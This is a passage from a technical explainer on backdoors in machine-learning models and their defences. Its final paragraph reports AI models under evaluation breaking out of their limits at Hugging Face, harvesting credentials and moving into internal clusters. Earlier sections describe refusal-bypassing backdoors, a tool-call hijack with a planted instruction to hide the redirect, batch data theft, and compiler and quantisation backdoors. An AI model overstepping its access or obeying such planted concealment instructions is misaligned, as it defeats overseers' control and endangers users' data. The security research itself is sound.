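| Shared, targeted | Through the model's own layers, disguised as data of the chosen class | 4.5% with stored constants, 11,380% without | Over 100 |
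| Interleaved | Through some layers and around others, with several detectors | 6.2–8.0% | 15–22 |

The checkerboard backdoor used a separate path. A shared path leaves no long side branch, but a targeted attack then needs a signal that makes the later layers output the chosen class, such as "car". Without stored constants, the graph must build that signal from operators on every run, which explains the very long running time in the table. Interleaved backdoors are harder to build and, according to Langford and colleagues, potentially very difficult to detect.

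All twelve types of backdoor worked on every triggered image in the CIFAR-10 tests, with no loss of normal accuracy. Backdoored and clean models trained from the same random starting point ended up with bit-for-bit identical weights. Examining the weights therefore can't reveal the backdoor, because honest training would have produced the same ones.

### Whether people notice

Langford and colleagues also tested whether people can find these backdoors by reading a model's Python code. They recruited eleven people from one university computer science department: five undergraduates, one graduate and five PhD candidates in fields related to machine learning. (Childress and colleagues call the participants "professional reviewers", which overstates their experience.)

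In the first part, participants saw the code for two models, had a minute to read each, and said which they preferred. Nobody had told them about backdoors. When one model had a backdoor, they chose it 12 times out of 36 (33%). Their reasons were mostly ones such as simplicity, coding style and familiarity, and the few who noticed the malicious code dismissed it.

This figure is hard to interpret because the two models in each pair had different architectures. Nobody preferred the backdoored MobileNetV2 to MNASNet, while four out of five preferred the backdoored Swin Transformer to MaxViT. The participants might have made the same choices if all the models had been clean.

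In the second, more informative part, participants knew that backdoors were possible and had two minutes to point out anything suspicious in a model. They found the backdoor in 37% of attempts on backdoored models (11 of 30 by the paper's model-by-model counts, although its printed total is 10), but were unsure in about half of these cases. They also suspected something in 10 of 25 attempts on clean models. The most common false alarm was standard code that downloads pretrained weights.

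Four of five participants found the backdoor in EfficientNetV2, but only one of six found the backdoor in the Swin Transformer. That backdoor used Cyrillic and Coptic letters that look like an ordinary "x", and the code editor had displayed a warning about unusual characters.

Langford and colleagues describe the results as anecdotal because the sample was small. Two minutes is also much less time than a security review would take. The study does suggest that a backdoor can get past someone who only glances through a model's code before using it, as many people do when choosing a model.

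The paper's abstract also claims that language models outperformed humans, but only one of the two tested did. In January 2024, Langford and colleagues gave the same six backdoored models to Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, using three differently worded questions. Bard clearly identified three of the six backdoors with each of two wordings, and two backdoors with the third. It also flagged harmless components and sometimes refused to answer. GPT-3.5 found almost nothing. Both systems are now well out of date, so the results are a poor guide to what current models could do.

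### ShadowLogic and language models

The experiments so far involved image classifiers and model definitions written in Python. Schulz and colleagues extended the idea to finished language models stored as ONNX files. Their work was supported by HiddenLayer, a security company that sells a scanner for malicious models and so has a commercial interest in the threat.

Companies train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. Earlier research found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's activations, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers. Moving the activations one way along it makes the model more likely to comply. ShadowLogic stores a vector based on this finding in the graph and adds operators that apply it when a secret phrase appears in the prompt. Without the phrase, the activations pass through unchanged.

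Schulz and colleagues tested two small models on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. Before the change, neither model complied with any of them. With the trigger phrase, the attack success rate was 62% for Microsoft's Phi-3 mini and 70% for Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. The extra operators increased response time by 1.2%, or about 5 milliseconds. The evidence that normal behaviour is unaffected is weaker, because they say that ordinary responses looked the same as before but give no benchmark scores.

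These success rates are well below the 100% that Langford and colleagues achieved. A graph can test for a phrase exactly, so the gap probably comes from the backdoor's effect on the model rather than from trigger detection. In the image classifiers, the backdoor's signal overwhelmed or replaced the model's answer. ShadowLogic only pushes the activations towards compliance, so the output still depends on the weights.

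*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) describes a related design for models that take both images and text. When a trigger is present, the backdoor adds values to the model's intermediate activations. The same mechanism compromised answers to questions about images, the analysis of harmful content and the ranking of search results. It also biased image classification towards promoting a brand.

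### How far the claims of persistence go

Schulz and colleagues did not test whether ShadowLogic survives fine-tuning. They call its survival plausible, relying on an experiment that HiddenLayer published in August 2025. *Persistent Backdoors* (Ring and Divyanshu, 2025) compares a graph-level backdoor with one made by fine-tuning on mislabelled images, using a small convolutional network that detects whether a camera image contains a person. Both backdoors were designed to make the model output "no person" when the image had a red square in the corner.

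| Model | Accuracy on normal images | Triggered images classified as "no person" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.77% | 36.16% |
| Graph-level backdoor | 76.77% | 100% |
| The same, after clean fine-tuning | 77.43% | 100% |
| Weight-level backdoor | 67.39% | 73.82% |
| The same, after clean fine-tuning | 77.32% | 35.68% |

The clean model already missed the person in 36.16% of the images with a red square, so fine-tuning removed the weight-level backdoor completely. Ring and Divyanshu understate this result by saying only that the backdoor's success more than halved. Fine-tuning did not affect the graph-level backdoor, which also survived conversion from PyTorch to ONNX and then to TensorRT, Nvidia's format for fast execution.

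The comparison overstates the graph-level attack's advantage because the weight-level backdoor was a poor one. It reduced normal accuracy by more than nine percentage points and failed on a quarter of triggered images from the start. The best weight-level attacks do much better. For example, Cui and colleagues reported a backdoor in language models that kept over 99% of its effect through fine-tuning.

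Applying the result to ShadowLogic also requires caution. In the camera model, the graph replaces the output with a fixed answer when the trigger is present, so the weights make no difference. The ShadowLogic vector was calculated from the activations of a particular set of weights. Light fine-tuning may leave those activations similar enough for the vector to work, but after retraining from random weights, there would be no reason to expect the same vector to control refusals. The operators that detect the phrase would remain, but they could lose their effect.

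### Altered tool calls

To use a tool, such as a program that fetches web pages, a language model writes a structured request called a tool call, which other software carries out. The user often sees only the model's final reply.

*Agentic ShadowLogic* (Divyanshu, 2026), a HiddenLayer post, demonstrates a graph-level backdoor that exploits this in an ONNX version of Microsoft's Phi-4. When the model was about to request a web page, the added operators changed the address to send the request through the attacker's server. The server recorded the request, fetched the real page and returned it. The user received the expected content, and the model's reply showed no sign of the redirection.

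This backdoor's detector examines what the model is about to write, so an ordinary request for a web page triggers it without a secret phrase. ShadowLogic requires somebody to put the phrase in the prompt, which mainly benefits a person who wants the model to misbehave. This backdoor can harm any user whose work involves the web, with no further action by the attacker. Filters that check prompts for suspicious text would miss it because the prompt contains none.

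The attacker's server could also alter what it returned. In a second demonstration, the server added a hidden instruction to the page telling the model not to reveal the address it had used. When the user asked which address the model had used, the model gave the original address.

Divyanshu reports no success rate, so it isn't clear how reliably the attack works. Divyanshu says such backdoors can survive fine-tuning, but cites earlier HiddenLayer work for this and does not test it on Phi-4.

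### Whether the added operators are visible

The malicious operators in all these attacks are visible in the graph, so inspecting it may be enough to find them in a small model. Ring and Divyanshu published a drawing of their camera model's ONNX graph. The clean version is a single chain of operators, while the backdoored one has extra branches that examine the red, green and blue parts of the image and then rejoin the chain.

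Larger models are harder to judge. Langford and colleagues point to YOLOv5, a widely used program for finding objects in images, whose harmless graph has a section that looks much like a backdoor. The viewing tool matters too. Netron displays the operators in an ONNX file, but torchviz, a tool for drawing PyTorch models, shows only components with learned weights and so omits most graph-level backdoors. PyTorch's own list of a model's layers also omits the added logic. Langford and colleagues recommend inspecting the compiled graph after all optimisation, but warn that this isn't foolproof.

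Reviewers can narrow their search for a backdoor because its detector needs data whose meaning the attacker knows in advance, and most values inside a model have no fixed meaning until training is finished. Bober-Irizar and colleagues therefore suggested rejecting any graph with a direct connection from the input to a late layer. This would catch the checkerboard backdoor but not every later design. A GoogLeNet backdoor in the user study used only the model's own output values, and one of eight participants found it. Reviewers would have to trace the input, the output and any part of the model whose weights are frozen. Narrowing the search this way only helps if the attacker doesn't know the final weights. Someone who tampers with a finished model, as Schulz and colleagues did, can use values from anywhere inside it.

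Banning suspicious operators doesn't work well, because the same logic can be built in too many other ways. In a random search, Langford and colleagues found 1,067 exact ways to build a NAND gate from four common operators, and the number rises steeply with more operators. They suggest instead banning long runs of operators without weights, with exceptions for legitimate cases such as the Mish activation function. Schulz and colleagues say they disguised ShadowLogic's conditional step as matrix multiplication, the most common operation in a language model.

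Disguising a backdoor can hide it from someone who has only the suspect graph, but doesn't protect it from comparison with a trusted copy. Schulz and colleagues recommend this check because their own attack adds operators that the original lacks. But the user has to know which copy to trust. Langford and colleagues note that the ResNet-18 in PyTorch's official collection differs from the one in the original research paper, and that a popular community version differs again. Users are accustomed to small differences like these and seldom ask why they exist.

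## Graphs that leak one user's data to another

The backdoors described so far act on the request that triggers them. When a server runs requests from several people together, a tampered graph can also carry data from one person's request into another's.

### Why requests share a pass

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the processor must read the model's weights from memory for each token. With a single request, the processor spends most of its time reading weights rather than doing arithmetic. Servers therefore group requests from several users into a batch and use each weight they read for the whole batch. *Optimus* (2026), a paper on running language models efficiently, describes the usual method, continuous batching, in which new requests join the batch as others finish.

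A company that ran every request alone to keep its users' data separate would leave much of its hardware idle. According to *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026), memory speed remains the bottleneck on an Nvidia H100 processor until a batch contains about 25 to 49 requests.

Inside the model, a batch is a tensor X with one row (or block of rows) for each user. Isolation between users requires that

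F(X)ᵢ = f(xᵢ) for every user i

where F is the model applied to the whole batch, f is the model applied to one request, and xᵢ is user i's input. In other words, each user's output depends only on that user's input. Computer scientists call this property non-interference.

Most layers automatically keep different users' rows in a batch separate. For example, the matrix multiplication XW multiplies each row of X by the same weights and never combines two rows, whatever numbers W contains. If the whole graph keeps rows separate, no weight-level attack can send one user's data to another. An attacker needs a graph that mixes rows, and can create one by adding operators.

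### A backdoor that crosses the batch

Küchler, Petrov and colleagues built such backdoors for language models in ONNX format (*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, 2025, accepted at the machine learning security conference SaTML). In their threat model, the attacker changes the graph before somebody deploys it, for example by converting a popular model to ONNX and publishing the result. The attacker later sends the server an ordinary request that contains the trigger. The server's own software contains no malicious code and works correctly.

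The attacker does not choose who shares the batch, so it is hard to target a particular person. Küchler and colleagues consider untargeted attacks the greater threat, such as eavesdropping on whoever is in the batch or steering strangers' replies to support a phishing campaign. The attacker must also be able to send requests to the server, so the attack does not work against a copy of the model that one person runs privately.

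The trigger detector reads values that the model stores for the start of each prompt. The model keeps these values until the reply is complete, so the backdoor stays active for every token. The backdoor then carries out whichever of three attacks the graph contains.

| Attack | What the added operators do | What the attacker obtains | What the attacker cannot obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set | Replace the victim's output with the attacker's | Control of the reply the victim receives | The victim's prompt or real reply |
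| Get | Copy the victim's output to the attacker's position | The victim's reply, while the victim notices nothing | The victim's prompt, or any control over the reply |
| Steer | Push the victim's activations in a chosen direction | Influence over the reply, such as making the model refuse or repeat the prompt | Exact control of the wording |

The set and get attacks cannot recover the prompt itself because the model has already turned the text into internal values by the time the detector fires. Steering can make the model repeat the prompt in its reply, so Küchler and colleagues list the victim's input among the things steering can steal. But that reply goes to the victim, so the attacker would presumably still need something like the get attack to read it. The researchers measured only whether the model repeated the prompt.

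They ran no experiments on the set and get attacks, which they say work 100% of the time by definition because the operators simply copy data. The copying does always work, but using it against real traffic could be harder. Their published example assumes that the attacker is first in the batch and the victim second, which an attacker can't arrange. The example also copies the model's scores for the next token, not the finished text. If the server picks at random among high-scoring tokens, the attacker's version may differ in places from what the victim reads.

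The two attacks together add 19 operators to the more than 4,000 in Google's Gemma-2B-IT, and 8 kilobytes to its 5.7-gigabyte file. A reviewer reading the graph would probably miss the additions, but comparing the graph with a trusted copy would reveal them.

### How well steering works

To find a steering direction, Küchler and colleagues fine-tuned one or two layers on 100 texts paired with the reply they wanted. They stored the resulting change in the weights as a constant that the graph applies only when the trigger is present. They tried seven choices of layer in Gemma-2B-IT, Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct and Apertus-8B-Instruct. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across these choices, with the untampered model's rate in brackets.

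| Goal | Gemma | Qwen | Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the prompt, first wording | 7–88% (8%) | 83–100% (6%) | 86–99% (5%) |
| Repeat the prompt, second wording | 59–93% (8%) | 86–99% (6%) | 63–95% (5%) |
| Refuse the request | 9–100% (0%) | 40–100% (29%) | 25–100% (11%) |
| Threaten to report the user | 3–99% (2%) | 85–100% (0%) | 34–100% (0%) |

The choice of layer matters a lot, especially for Gemma. With one pair of layers, the tampered Gemma repeated prompts no more often than the original under the first wording, but reached its best result, 93%, under the second. An attacker can test every layer before publishing the model and keep the best one. The best choice worked at least 88% of the time for every goal and model.

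The measure of success was crude: a reply counted as a refusal if it contained the word "sorry", which partly explains why the untampered Qwen scored 29%. Some successful replies would also alarm the user. In one example, a user mentioned a stomach ache and the steered Gemma repeatedly threatened to report them to a security team for inappropriate language.

### How the Batch Isolation Checker works

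Küchler and colleagues also built a defence, the Batch Isolation Checker, which examines an ONNX graph before anyone deploys it. It follows labels through the graph in three steps:

1. **Label the inputs.** Every number in user 1's input gets the label 1, every number in user 2's gets the label 2, and so on. Weights get a neutral label because they belong to no user.
2. **Pass the labels on.** Each operator has a rule for working out the labels of its outputs from those of its inputs. If an output number could depend on several inputs, the rule combines their labels.
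3. **Check the outputs.** User 1's output should carry only the label 1, and user 2's only the label 2. Any other user's label means a possible leak.

Recording every label would be impractical. In a batch of 32 users, a number could depend on any of 2³² (about 4.3 billion) combinations of them. The checker instead keeps only the smallest and largest label for each number. If the two are equal, at most one user influenced it. If they differ, at least two did, and it doesn't matter which. The rule for combining two pairs is

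(a, b) ⋆ (c, d) = (min(a, c), max(b, d))

The neutral label is (+∞, −∞), which leaves any label it is combined with unchanged. Combining labels can only lower the minimum or raise the maximum, so once two users' data have mixed, no later operator can hide the mixing.

Suppose user 1's input is (1, 5) and user 2's is (4, 2). The first graph adds a weight vector (10, 20) to each row. The second finds the largest number in the whole batch, which is 5, and divides every number by it.

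| | User 1's values | User 1's labels | User 2's values | User 2's labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1, 5 | (1, 1) | 4, 2 | (2, 2) | |
| After adding the weights | 11, 25 | (1, 1) | 14, 22 | (2, 2) | Pass |
| After dividing by the batch maximum | 0.2, 1 | (1, 2) | 0.8, 0.4 | (1, 2) | Fail |

The addition leaves user 1's label unchanged at (min(1, +∞), max(1, −∞)) = (1, 1). The batch maximum combines (1, 1) with (2, 2) to give (1, 2), and the division gives every output that label. The graph actually leaks data, because user 2, who knows they sent a 4 and got back 0.8, can work out that user 1's largest number was 5. If the graph took a separate maximum for each row, it would pass.

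Operators that move data need more elaborate rules, because the labels have to move with the numbers. In the get attack, the victim's label arrives in the attacker's row along with the stolen output, so the graph fails the check. If a random number determines which row an operator copies, the checker has to assume the operator could copy any row.

The labels track possible influence, so the checker can reject a harmless graph. If a graph multiplied the batch maximum by zero before using it, nothing would leak, but the labels would still be mixed.

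### Unintended leaks on Hugging Face

Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on models from the ONNX Community, a collection on Hugging Face. They excluded repositories with restrictive licences, which left 519 of 546, and then removed redundant versions, which left 1,680 model files.

| Result | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proven isolated | 361 | 21.5% |
| Leak found | 269 | 16.0% |
| Neither | 1,050 | 62.5% |

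The 1,050 files without a verdict could be safe or unsafe. A file could go without a verdict because it failed ONNX's own validity check, contained tensors whose sizes the researchers couldn't fix in advance, didn't use batching, or included an operator for which the checker had no rule. Even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes on a server without a graphics processor, so computing time was not the obstacle.

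None of the 269 leaks was a backdoor. They came from DynamicQuantizeLinear, a standard operator that saves memory by converting a model's intermediate values to 8-bit whole numbers. It chooses the step between neighbouring whole numbers while the model is running. According to the operator's reference page, ONNX's *DynamicQuantizeLinear*, the step size is

scale = (max(0, largest value) − min(0, smallest value)) / 255

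The largest and smallest values come from the whole input tensor, which includes every user's data in the batch. Suppose all the values are zero or above, and one of the attacker's is 0.31. If the largest value in the batch is the victim's 2.55, the scale is 0.01, and the operator stores 0.31 as 31 steps, or exactly 0.31. If the victim's value is 7.65 instead, the scale is 0.03, and the operator rounds 0.31 to 10 steps, or 0.30, so the victim's data has changed the attacker's result.

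Küchler and colleagues thought this leak might be difficult to exploit. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues have since done so in the laboratory (*Quantamination*, 2026). Their attacker records small shifts in the model's output, then tries candidate tokens in the victim's place until one produces the same shift. On three small language models, with two users in the batch, this recovered 99.6–100% of the victim's tokens in the runs that finished within four hours. In the main tests, 88–100% of runs finished in that time, but only 8–12% did when a model trained on children's stories was used to recover news or encyclopedia text.

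The attack would be harder on a commercial service. The largest of the three models had only 135 million weights, and two outputs counted as a match only if they agreed to within about one part in a million. When Foerster and colleagues sent the same prompt to a commercial service 20 times, with randomness supposedly turned off, the outputs still varied noticeably.

The leak disappears if the software calculates a separate scale for each token, as many language-model servers already do. Foerster and colleagues list defaults that still use one scale for the whole tensor, including dynamic quantisation in ONNX Runtime and PyTorch and an 8-bit mode of vLLM, a popular server program. Someone who quantises a clean model with these settings can therefore introduce a leak accidentally.

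Some mixture-of-experts models can also leak data between users because of how they route tokens. In expert-choice routing, each component network picks a limited number of tokens from the whole batch, so one user's text can displace another's. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, used this to recover 4,833 of 4,838 characters of secret words. Their attacker had major advantages, including control over where the victim's text sat in the batch and an alphabet of only 27 characters to guess from. The researchers also modified the first two layers of a model called Mixtral to use this routing and rounded some of its weights to make the attack easier. A backdoor planted in the graph needs no guessing, because the graph's operators copy the victim's output directly.

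### What the proof covers

The checker verifies a model for only one set of input sizes. An attacker could write a backdoor that activates only at a particular batch or prompt size, so Küchler and colleagues say that companies must check every variant they deploy. The checker also requires tensor sizes that don't depend on the data, and it cannot yet handle models whose graph is determined only at runtime.

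The proof holds only if the compiler translates the graph faithfully and the surrounding software keeps users' stored data apart. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) describes tests in which the second condition failed on llama-server, a program for serving models to several clients. One client could restore another's saved session in all 200 trials, because the server checked that each client had a valid key but not whose session it was. The paper also examines timing leaks, which are possible because a server can reply faster when it has recently processed a prompt with the same beginning. Neither problem is in the graph, so a model with a perfect result from the checker could still run on a server that leaks data.

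A model can pass and still have a backdoor. ShadowLogic, for example, changes only the reply to the prompt that contains its trigger, so it works without breaking isolation.

Isolation is easier to prove because its definition doesn't depend on what the model should answer. The checker only has to show that no path leads from one user's input to another's output. This is feasible for ONNX graphs because they branch far less than ordinary programs and each operator has a fixed definition. The checker may reject some safe graphs, but the proof is still valid for those that pass.

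Proving that a model contains no backdoor would require a definition of correct behaviour for every possible input, and nobody has one for a chatbot. Comparing the model with honestly trained ones may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that some backdoors escape every efficient test, even one that examines all the weights. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows that, for a large class of deep networks, backdoored models can be statistically so close to honest ones that even unlimited computing power would not reliably distinguish them. These backdoors come from the attacker's choice of weights, which the isolation proof can largely ignore because a matrix multiplication keeps users' rows apart whatever the weights are.

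## Backdoors that appear when a model is compiled or converted

The Batch Isolation Checker examines the graph in an ONNX file, but the graph that runs is often different. Before a compiler translates a model into machine code, it rewrites the graph to make it faster, for example by fusing two neighbouring operators into one. Conversion between formats can also rewrite the graph, and quantisation changes the weights.

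The model that runs can therefore misbehave even if the published one passed every test. This can happen in three ways:

| Case | Published model | Compiler or converter | Model that runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious compiler | Clean | Contains the attacker's code | Has a backdoor |
| Exploited compiler | Has weights prepared by an attacker | Honest | Has a backdoor |
| Ordinary error | Clean | Honest but faulty | Gives some wrong answers |

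### A malicious compiler

In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a compiler could add hidden behaviour to a program whose source code was clean. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022; presented at SaTML in 2024) applied this idea to neural networks.

ImpNet modifies TVM, a widely used compiler for neural networks. TVM translates a model from a graph of operators into a more detailed description that covers memory and parallel execution, and then into code for a particular processor. ImpNet adds a trigger detector to the graph just before TVM translates it into the detailed description. The detector's output determines whether the model returns its real answer or the attacker's.

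A graph-level backdoor added by a compiler doesn't exist until compilation, so the training data, weights and Python model definition that a user would normally inspect are all clean. The published model's hash also matches that of the trusted copy. Retraining doesn't remove the backdoor permanently, because the compiler adds it again the next time somebody compiles the model.

Testing the compiled model on ordinary inputs is also unlikely to expose the backdoor. The text trigger is a particular spacing between repeated uses of a word such as "and". The paper's example has 9⁷ (about 4.8 million) possible patterns, and the chosen one did not occur in Wikipedia. The image trigger is a patch of 10 × 10 pixels with 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, whose colours vary by a single step, too little for a person to see.

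Clifford and colleagues describe the backdoor as undetectable to anyone who can only query the model. This claim is too strong for the text trigger, because a defender who already knew the style of trigger and the range of spacings could use a computer to try the 4.8 million patterns. The image trigger has far too many patterns for such a search.

In tests by Clifford and colleagues, the attack worked on 100% of triggered inputs and did not change the results on clean ones. For example, a filter for harmful text classified a violent passage as harmless when it contained the trigger. They also examined a compiled language model with Ghidra, a tool for analysing machine code. The backdoor had added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function, in a program several times that size. The names of the new functions hinted at their purpose, but an attacker who distributes the compiled model could remove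 those names. Clifford and colleagues conclude that finding the backdoor in machine code is impractical unless the defender knows what to look for.

The attacker still has to get malicious code to the user. Clifford and colleagues consider three routes:

- publishing a model that is already compiled
- distributing a compiler whose source code the user doesn't check
- contributing code with a hidden backdoor to an existing compiler

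Careful line-by-line review could stop the third, but they say developers rarely do this. They point out that attackers got a malicious dependency into a test version of PyTorch in December 2022, but don't claim that it altered any models.

One possible defence is to run the compiled model twice, adding slight random noise to the input the second time. The noise should destroy the trigger, so two completely different answers would suggest a backdoor. However, this doubles the computation, and an attacker could design a trigger that survives noise. Clifford and colleagues instead call for proof of where every part of the system came from, which would include a reproducible conversion process.

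An attacker can also target a model after it is compiled. Clifford and colleagues cite DeepPayload, a 2021 attack in which Li and colleagues reverse-engineered compiled models and inserted a backdoor into them. This approach requires access to each compiled model, whereas a malicious compiler can affect every model compiled with it.

### An honest compiler that an attacker exploits

An attacker may be able to backdoor a model through compilation without modifying the compiler. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) prepared models that behaved normally until an official, unmodified compiler processed them.

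Their attack uses rounding errors. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can affect its result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 + 0.4 = 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101

In the first calculation, 100.4 rounds down to 100 each time. In the second, the two small numbers combine before rounding, and 100.8 rounds up to 101. Unlike exact addition, rounded addition is not associative, so grouping the numbers differently can change the result.

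Compilers regroup calculations to save time, which can change how results are rounded. The differences are usually tiny because the standard 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits. Chen and colleagues compared three image classifiers before and after compilation, using 100 test images for each. The compiled models' scores always differed from the originals, by at most about one part in a million, but the predicted class never changed.

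To exploit such a difference, the attacker has to amplify it. Suppose part of a network subtracts 100 from the sum above and applies ReLU, and that the original model uses the first grouping while the compiled model uses the second. The original model computes relu(100 − 100) = 0, but the compiled model computes relu(101 − 100) = 1. Later layers then receive a signal that was absent before compilation, and suitable weights can make that signal determine the model's output.

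The models that Chen and colleagues prepared work in a similar way. The trigger, a small patch in the corner of an image, brings certain values in an early layer close to a threshold. The values stay just below it in the original model, but rounding differences in the compiled model push them above it. Clean images usually leave these values below the threshold in both versions. The researchers fine-tuned the later layers to output the attacker's chosen class only when the values exceed the threshold.

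This is a weight-level attack, since the graph has no added operators and the compiler does what its developers intended. A hash comparison may not help, because an attacker who publishes the model as their own work can provide a matching hash.

### How well the attack works

Chen and colleagues tested six image classifiers with three compilers (PyTorch's `torch.compile`, TVM and ONNX Runtime) on an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics card, for a total of 36 combinations.

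Before compilation, the trigger produced the attacker's class in 0.6–10.8% of cases, about the rate expected from guessing. The paper's abstract gives the success rate after compilation as 100%, but the detailed results range from 96.64% to 100%. The rate was exactly 100% in 20 of the 36 combinations, and all four results below 99% came from one model. On clean images, the original and compiled versions agreed at least 99.91% of the time.

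The attack also worked on two other compilers, TensorRT and one based on MLIR, with 100% success on both. It succeeded 99% of the time on two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa. The tests did not include a modern chatbot.

Before compilation, when the trigger had no effect, four backdoor detectors (Neural Cleanse, SCAn, MM-BD and STRIP) gave the prepared models scores similar to those of clean ones. This doesn't show that the detectors would miss the backdoor in a compiled model. Some detection methods would be hard to apply to compiled models because these often lack the functions needed to calculate gradients.

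The attacker also benefits from knowing which compiler and hardware the victim will use. Some backdoors prepared for one combination worked on all the others, but many transferred less well. An attacker can use this dependence to target only certain users. One model that the researchers prepared for `torch.compile` on a graphics card had a 99.79% attack success rate there, but in the five other settings the rate was about what guessing would give.

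Fine-tuning three models before compilation cut the attack's success rate from about 100% to 24%, 18% and 5%. Chen and colleagues consider this an insufficient defence because the rates for clean models were lower still, at about 10%, 10% and 1%. Even so, fine-tuning one of these models would remove most of the attacker's control.

### Natural triggers in popular models

Chen and colleagues also looked for inputs on which compilation changes a model's answer even though nobody has planted a backdoor. They compiled 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face with `torch.compile` and found such inputs, which they call natural triggers, for 31 of them.

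For each model, the researchers adjusted ordinary photographs until the model's two highest scores were almost equal. At that point, a tiny rounding difference can change which class comes first. When compilation changed the answer, they replaced the less important pixels with random values, as long as the answer still changed in at least 80% of trials. They called the remaining pixels the trigger.

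Natural triggers are much weaker evidence of danger than planted ones. A planted trigger is a small patch that an attacker can add to almost any image to make the model output a class chosen in advance. A natural trigger has to keep the model's top two classes nearly tied, and the answer normally changes only to the class that was already in second place. It can also take up much of the image. In one example, the researchers could replace 25,373 pixels, so if the image was 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for such models, about half of it had to stay fixed.

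The search shows that agreement on a sample of ordinary images does not prove that a model and its compiled version always agree. The researchers looked specifically for inputs on which the model was almost undecided, so 31% is not an estimate of the share of popular models with usable backdoors.

### Weights that become malicious when quantised

Quantisation gives an attacker a larger difference to exploit. It rounds the weights, so many different full-precision models become the same quantised model. An attacker can therefore choose weights that behave well at full precision but produce a backdoored model after rounding.

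Suppose the difference between two weights, 1.4 and 0.6, suppresses a backdoor in a model. The difference is 0.8 at full precision. If quantisation rounds both weights to the nearest whole number, each becomes 1, and the difference that suppressed the backdoor disappears.

Clifford and colleagues cite a backdoor by Ma and colleagues, first released in 2021, that stayed dormant at full precision and became active after quantisation. They list its average success rate as 99.7%, with almost no change in normal accuracy. Chen and colleagues cite four papers on such attacks. The latest, by Egashira and colleagues in 2024, concerned large language models.

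Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguish their compiler attack from quantisation attacks by what causes the model's behaviour to change. Quantisation deliberately changes the weights, and a careful user knows that the new model may behave differently. Users generally assume that compilation preserves behaviour, so they have less reason to repeat their safety tests afterwards. The compiler attack is harder to carry out, because it has to amplify differences from compilation that are normally too small to matter.

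Testing only the original model misses both kinds of attack. Someone who quantises a model for others, as third-party converters on model hubs often do, could also unknowingly activate such a backdoor.

### Ordinary errors in conversion and compilation

Most differences between a published model and the one that runs are not caused by an attacker. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) examined reported failures in two tools that convert PyTorch and TensorFlow models to ONNX. The converter crashed in 56% of these failures and produced a wrong model in 33%. These percentages don't show how often conversion goes wrong, because the paper looked only at reported failures. Wrong models are more worrying for security than crashes because the user may not notice them.

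Researchers look for such errors with differential testing, which runs two versions of a model on the same inputs and compares the outputs. *OODTE* (Louloudakis and Rajan, 2025) applies this method to the ONNX Optimizer, the standard tool for simplifying ONNX graphs, to see whether optimisation changes a model's accuracy. The optimiser rewrites the graph in separate steps, called passes, so a tester can also look for the pass that caused a problem.

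*DiTOX* (Louloudakis and Rajan, 2026) found 15 problems, 14 of them previously unknown. They included crashes and losses of accuracy, and affected 9 of the optimiser's 47 passes as well as the tool more generally. Louloudakis and Rajan reported all 15 to the developers.

Compiler bugs can have serious effects. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) describes how a bug in `torch.compile` prevented OLMo, a large language model, from training properly. The bug caused no crash or error message. *May the Feedback Be with You!* (2025) reports another PyTorch bug, in which the compiler fused several operators incorrectly and the model gave wrong outputs. It has an entry in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities, CVE-2025-46148, although it was an ordinary programming mistake.

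An attacker could in principle design a model around a known bug, much as Chen and colleagues designed theirs around rounding. Developers can fix a bug, but some rounding differences are unavoidable if compilers are free to regroup calculations.

Differential testing works best on errors that affect ordinary inputs. It would probably miss ImpNet, because the compiled model gives exactly the right answers until it receives the trigger. It would also miss the models prepared by Chen and colleagues unless the test inputs included the trigger or something very similar.

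### Whether anyone has found such a backdoor in use

Childress and colleagues write in their survey that Protect AI, a company that scans models for security problems, provided the first confirmed examples of compiler-level backdoors outside the laboratory. They say that hidden branches entered the models during export to ONNX or saving in TensorFlow's format.

The source they cite, Protect AI's *Understanding Model Threats*, does not support this. It explains what a warning about an ONNX backdoor means and describes such backdoors in general terms, but it identifies no confirmed case and does not mention compilers or export tools as a cause. Protect AI's progress report *4M Models Scanned* (2025) says the company had extended its backdoor detection to TensorFlow and identified "additional architectural backdoors", but it does not explain how they got into the models or show that any of them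 worked. The report's total of 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues covers every kind of problem the scanner looks for.

Elsewhere in the same survey, Childress and colleagues more cautiously call the flagged branches suspicious rather than confirmed, and note that no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger them. Palo Alto Networks' July 2026 warning, *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC*, similarly labels an ONNX model "Suspicious" under the backdoor rule but does not explain where the flagged structure came from. Such a label is not evidence that a compiler inserted a backdoor, or that the model contains one at all.

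## Code that runs while a model is being loaded

In a load-time attack, the attacker's code runs before the model has computed anything, whereas a backdoor, whether it came with the file or appeared during compilation, has no effect until someone runs the model. The attacker's code has the same permissions as the person who opened the file, so it can read that person's documents and passwords, contact other machines or install more software. Among the payloads that researchers have found in shared models, Kellas and colleagues list credential theft and reverse shells, which let an attacker send commands to the victim's computer.

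An attacker can also use one infected machine to reach others. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which started with a malicious dataset rather than a model. The dataset exploited two weaknesses to run code on one of the company's data-processing machines. The intruder, which OpenAI later identified as its own models under evaluation, then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters.

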